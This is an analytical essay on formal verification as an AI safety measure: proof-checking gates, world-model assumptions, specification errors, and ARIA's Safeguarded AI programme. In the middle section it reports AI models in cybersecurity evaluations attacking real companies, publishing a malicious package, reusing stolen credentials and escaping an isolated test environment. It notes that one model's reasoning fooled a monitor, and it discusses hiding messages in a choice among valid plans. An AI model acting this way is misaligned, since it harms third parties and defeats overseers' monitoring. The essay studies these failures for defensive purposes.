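Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that even with one, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. Dickson's example is the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers could guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

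Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who has a proof must still convince people that the world model is accurate, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

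Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs the British programme, replied to both critics in early 2025 that a model can be correct without being exact. The grid model gives only a range for demand, 600 to 680 megawatts, which can be correct even if nobody knows the exact figure. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

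This answers Dickson where physics or long experience limits what can happen. Records of a town's demand can support a range wide enough to be reliable and narrow enough to be useful. People's reactions are much harder to limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the action to be safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, the set might include a pedestrian walking in any direction at any plausible speed, and the car can keep its distance. But the possible reactions to an email include some terrible ones, so a verifier that required safety under all of them would reject every email. To approve any, it would have to leave some reactions out, and somebody would have to justify the omission.

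Other people's computers cause the same difficulty. An ordinary request to a stranger's server might trigger a bug that nobody has found. To prove that it won't, the gate would need an accurate model of that server, including its unknown bugs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible if AI is dangerous, because an AI system could reliably carry out a complicated plan only if it could predict the world well. This is reasonable for deliberate, complicated plans, but such a system needs to understand only the parts of the world its plan depends on, while a verifier has to cover every way an action could do harm. An agent can also do harm because it understands too little, as in the PocketOS case.

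Both sides have used machines that make DNA to order as an example. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant only a proof that the machine can't make anything outside a list of sequences approved by a safety board. With such an allowlist, the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

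Ammann would have a computer do more of the biology by checking every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. It would reject the virus if any pair might let the virus into a cell. Ammann accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the complete system is beyond current technology. The check would cover only infection of humans, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass. Omohundro's version is much easier to prove, but it doesn't help scientists with sequences the board hasn't assessed.

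### When the simulation was real

In 2026, a false assumption about a test environment let AI models break into real companies' computers. Anthropic had given Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. It was actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and neither company noticed until July.

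Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python users install software from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. In a separate exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

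Nobody had required these models to prove anything. But suppose a gate had demanded proof that each action would leave real computers unharmed, and its world model had included the statement "this machine has no internet access". The proof would have been trivial, since a machine with no connection can't affect anything outside it. The checker would have been right to accept it, but the package would still have gone to PyPI, because the environment Anthropic had described as offline was actually connected to the internet.

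Dickson raised this problem in 2024, asking how anyone could know that the machine described in the proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer is to combine proofs with cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. The checks and hardware would help if somebody had swapped the software or altered the machine. In Anthropic's case nobody had tampered with anything, so the checks would have revealed the problem only if they also covered the network settings.

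The framework's monitor could have done better, because any reply from the real internet contradicts the assumption that there is no connection, and a simple program can detect such a reply without analyzing the model's behavior. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the exercises live.

Operators can also enforce an assumption rather than just check it, for example by disconnecting the machine. But enforcement can also fail. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A proof that the isolation software works correctly could help prevent such an escape if it covers the part with the flaw.

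The incidents also suggest that an agent shouldn't choose the assumptions for its own proofs. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Early on, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When the researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

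Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. A separate checker that isn't trying to complete the task may therefore judge the assumptions better than the agent, even if it runs on the same model.

A monitor that tests a proof's assumptions should also rely on evidence the agent can't shape, such as a separate record of network traffic. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. The monitors would have caught two of the three main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

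### How strong is the guarantee, and for how long?

Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Dickson thinks they will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann replies that a guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as "there is at most a 1% chance that this part will exceed 15 °C". The 2024 paper allows probability limits as well as proofs, which supports Ammann. But Tegmark does speak of making harm impossible, which is close to the promise Dickson criticizes.

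However, some of the guarantees on Ammann's list are too weak for a gate. One kind ensures only that an estimate will become correct if the computer runs for long enough. That doesn't establish how wrong the estimate is when the gate has to allow or block an action.

Ammann accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods but thinks they can still be useful. An operator can approve a system for a limited time and renew the approval if the next check succeeds. If the check fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode, much as a Simplex design switches to its backup.

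Short approvals make each proof easier, but the risk that the model is wrong still adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 for each 15-minute approval on the grid:

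| Period | Approvals | Guaranteed chance of no violation |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 96 | 99.9% |
| One month | 2,880 | 97.2% |
| One year | 35,040 | 70.4% |

The real chance may be much better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm and the monitor may notice the error in time. But somebody also has to justify the value of ε. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 1 in 100,000, the operator would need about 300,000 consecutive approvals without a modelling error, which is more than eight years of data from one grid. Data from many similar grids could shorten that time.

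Renewable approvals also depend on harm appearing quickly and on a safe fallback. An overloaded line shows up on a meter within seconds, and the backup can reduce the flow. If an agent sends a customer bad advice, the harm may come months after the approval expires, and no backup can take the advice back. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds. So Ammann has a good answer for equipment that people can measure and control continuously, but Dickson's objection still applies to much of what agents do in an office.

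A very capable AI system might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check, for example by encoding a message in its choice among several valid plans. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. A looser rule could limit the number of acceptable answers. Choosing among 1,024 valid plans, for example, could convey up to 10 bits.

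The grid operator could demand the cheapest setting that meets the specification and break ties by a fixed rule, but a report or a customer email has no single correct version. One reader of Ammann's reply asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks with provably unique solutions. Neither the reply nor the discussion below it gives a figure.

### Who can write down what harm is?

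Specifying what counts as safe may be the hardest part. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove that a drone will never hurt people or that a chatbot will never misinform. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a rule against giving "harmful" advice would be very difficult to make precise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

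A rough substitute for harm can also fail once an AI system starts optimising for it. Suppose a company notices that harmful deletions usually involve recently opened files, so its specification forbids deleting any file opened in the last month. The rule may work well for ordinary clean-ups, but an agent that has to free space could wait until 32 days after the files were last opened, or delete a large archive that people need once a year. Default-deny wouldn't block either deletion, because the agent can prove that both meet the specification.

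Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can list states the system must never enter, such as an overloaded line, and leave usefulness to a separate requirement. AI tools can help people find gaps by generating surprising cases that the current rules allow. Experts and the public can also read a formal specification and argue about it, which is harder to do with the values a neural network has learned.

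These are good answers for a grid, where engineers already know most of the conditions to avoid. The method suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but Ammann thinks it is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open.

Hatfield-Dodds responded that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of any proposal to require proofs from every powerful AI system. It applies less to using proofs to protect particular infrastructure, where the feasible cases and the important ones overlap.

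Translating a written rule into a formal one also causes errors. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well models translate plain-language planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for describing starting conditions and goals. GPT-4o produced well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the intended problem. The best model with extra training for the task translated 34.2% correctly.

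For GPT-4o, about 71 of every 100 translations were therefore valid PDDL that described the wrong problem. A verifier wouldn't catch this error, because it has no access to what the person meant. It would check plans against the wrong problem, and people might trust the result more because it came with a proof.

These figures probably understate what current models can do, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. And the benchmark tests planning problems rather than safety rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the nine main claims in their review as "Very Low" and the other two as "Moderate", so later studies could change these conclusions a lot. But they found the same pattern in another formal language, where models usually got the grammar right but often got the meaning wrong. No study they reviewed brought the rate of wrong meanings below 10% for open-ended tasks.

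People can catch some of these errors, as they did for Soteria. A few hours of checking is little work for an airline whose cancellation policy stays the same for months, but it would be far too much for an assistant that gets a new kind of task every few minutes.

### What changes when proofs become cheap?

People have verified important software for years, but doing so has been expensive. A decade ago, a US military research programme called HACMS used verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter, and they withstood long attacks by security experts. The work needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system.

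AI is reducing that work. Ammann replied in early 2025 that the success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dantas and colleagues report a 2026 result for software from DafnyPro, which uses a language model to complete proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the best earlier system. But the benchmark's programs come with specifications, so the result doesn't show that AI can also work out what a program should do.

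Suppose a company needs 10 days to specify a piece of software and 90 days to prove that the software meets the specification. If AI makes the proof instant, the job takes 10 days instead of 100. The company can then save more time only by writing specifications faster, and each mistake in them now accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

Default-deny would still be less burdensome if proofs were easier to produce. Rice's theorem means that some safe programs will never have a proof, however good AI becomes, but an agent could quickly try many versions of a program until it found one it could prove safe. The gate would only need to check the final proof. If the specification had a loophole, however, a better prover would also be more likely to find an action that exploited it.

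Safeguarded AI, the programme Ammann directs, has changed course partly because of this progress. It is part of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In 2024, the programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind what it called gatekeepers, which verify what the AI does.

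Part of the money was meant for training specialised AI systems to write formal models and proofs. ARIA cancelled the competition for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

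Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled over dedicated wires.

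Developers can prove properties of the system an agent might attack instead of proving the agent's actions safe. A verified firewall at a power station can block unauthorised commands from any agent, including one whose developer never agreed to use a gate. This requires neither a model of the agent's intentions nor a general definition of harm. But the firewall protects only what is behind it, and it can't stop an agent with legitimate access to the power station from making a bad decision.

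As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, because people will still have to check those. The programme is therefore funding ways to help people review them, for example by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. If AI also helps to write the specifications, people have to judge whether it has suggested the right ones, which a proof checker can't do for them. One of the programme's open questions, according to Ammann, is how far people can rely on AI in this work.

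### Which agents could meet the requirement?

An operator could require proofs wherever it can state the dangerous outcomes precisely and limit what the surroundings might do. The table shows how this would apply to some of the examples:

| Action | What a proof could cover | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a power line | the line stays within its limit for 15 minutes | whether the demand range and meter readings are right |
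| Make a DNA sequence | the machine makes only approved sequences | which sequences to approve |
| Run a program that tidies a drive | it changes only files in the temporary folder | whether anybody needs those files |
| Email a customer | the message goes only to that customer and contains no protected data | whether the advice in it is good |

In the first two rows, people can make most of the remaining judgements in advance and reuse them for many actions, while the last two require at least some new judgement each time. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work. That may be true of infrastructure and industry, where one specification can serve thousands of similar machines. But an open-ended agent keeps encountering tasks that nobody has written a specification for, and a gate that required a full proof would block most of them.

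Workflows whose steps people fix in advance fall between these cases. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks a diagram of everything a workflow can do. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural faults and 55% broke a rule about when a person must approve a step. The check takes less than a second even for diagrams with 5,000 steps. But it works only if the diagram exists before the agent starts, and most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

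Tegmark's proposed law is less demanding than making harm physically impossible. It would ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, unless its developer can quantify its safety, just as drug companies must measure how often a medicine causes side effects. Developers can do this with measurements, without a formal proof. But a drug stays the same after its trial and doctors know whom it is for, whereas a new model, tool or kind of user could each require the developer of an open-ended agent to measure its safety again.

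A regulator or company could also require proof of only some properties. For example, every agent that handles payroll data might have to prove that its programs can't send the data outside the company, as TACIT already allows. Its operator would rely on tests, monitoring and human review for everything else. That would rule out one serious kind of harm without forbidding the agent to write emails. The agent could still pay the wrong person, so the operator would need a separate check for that.
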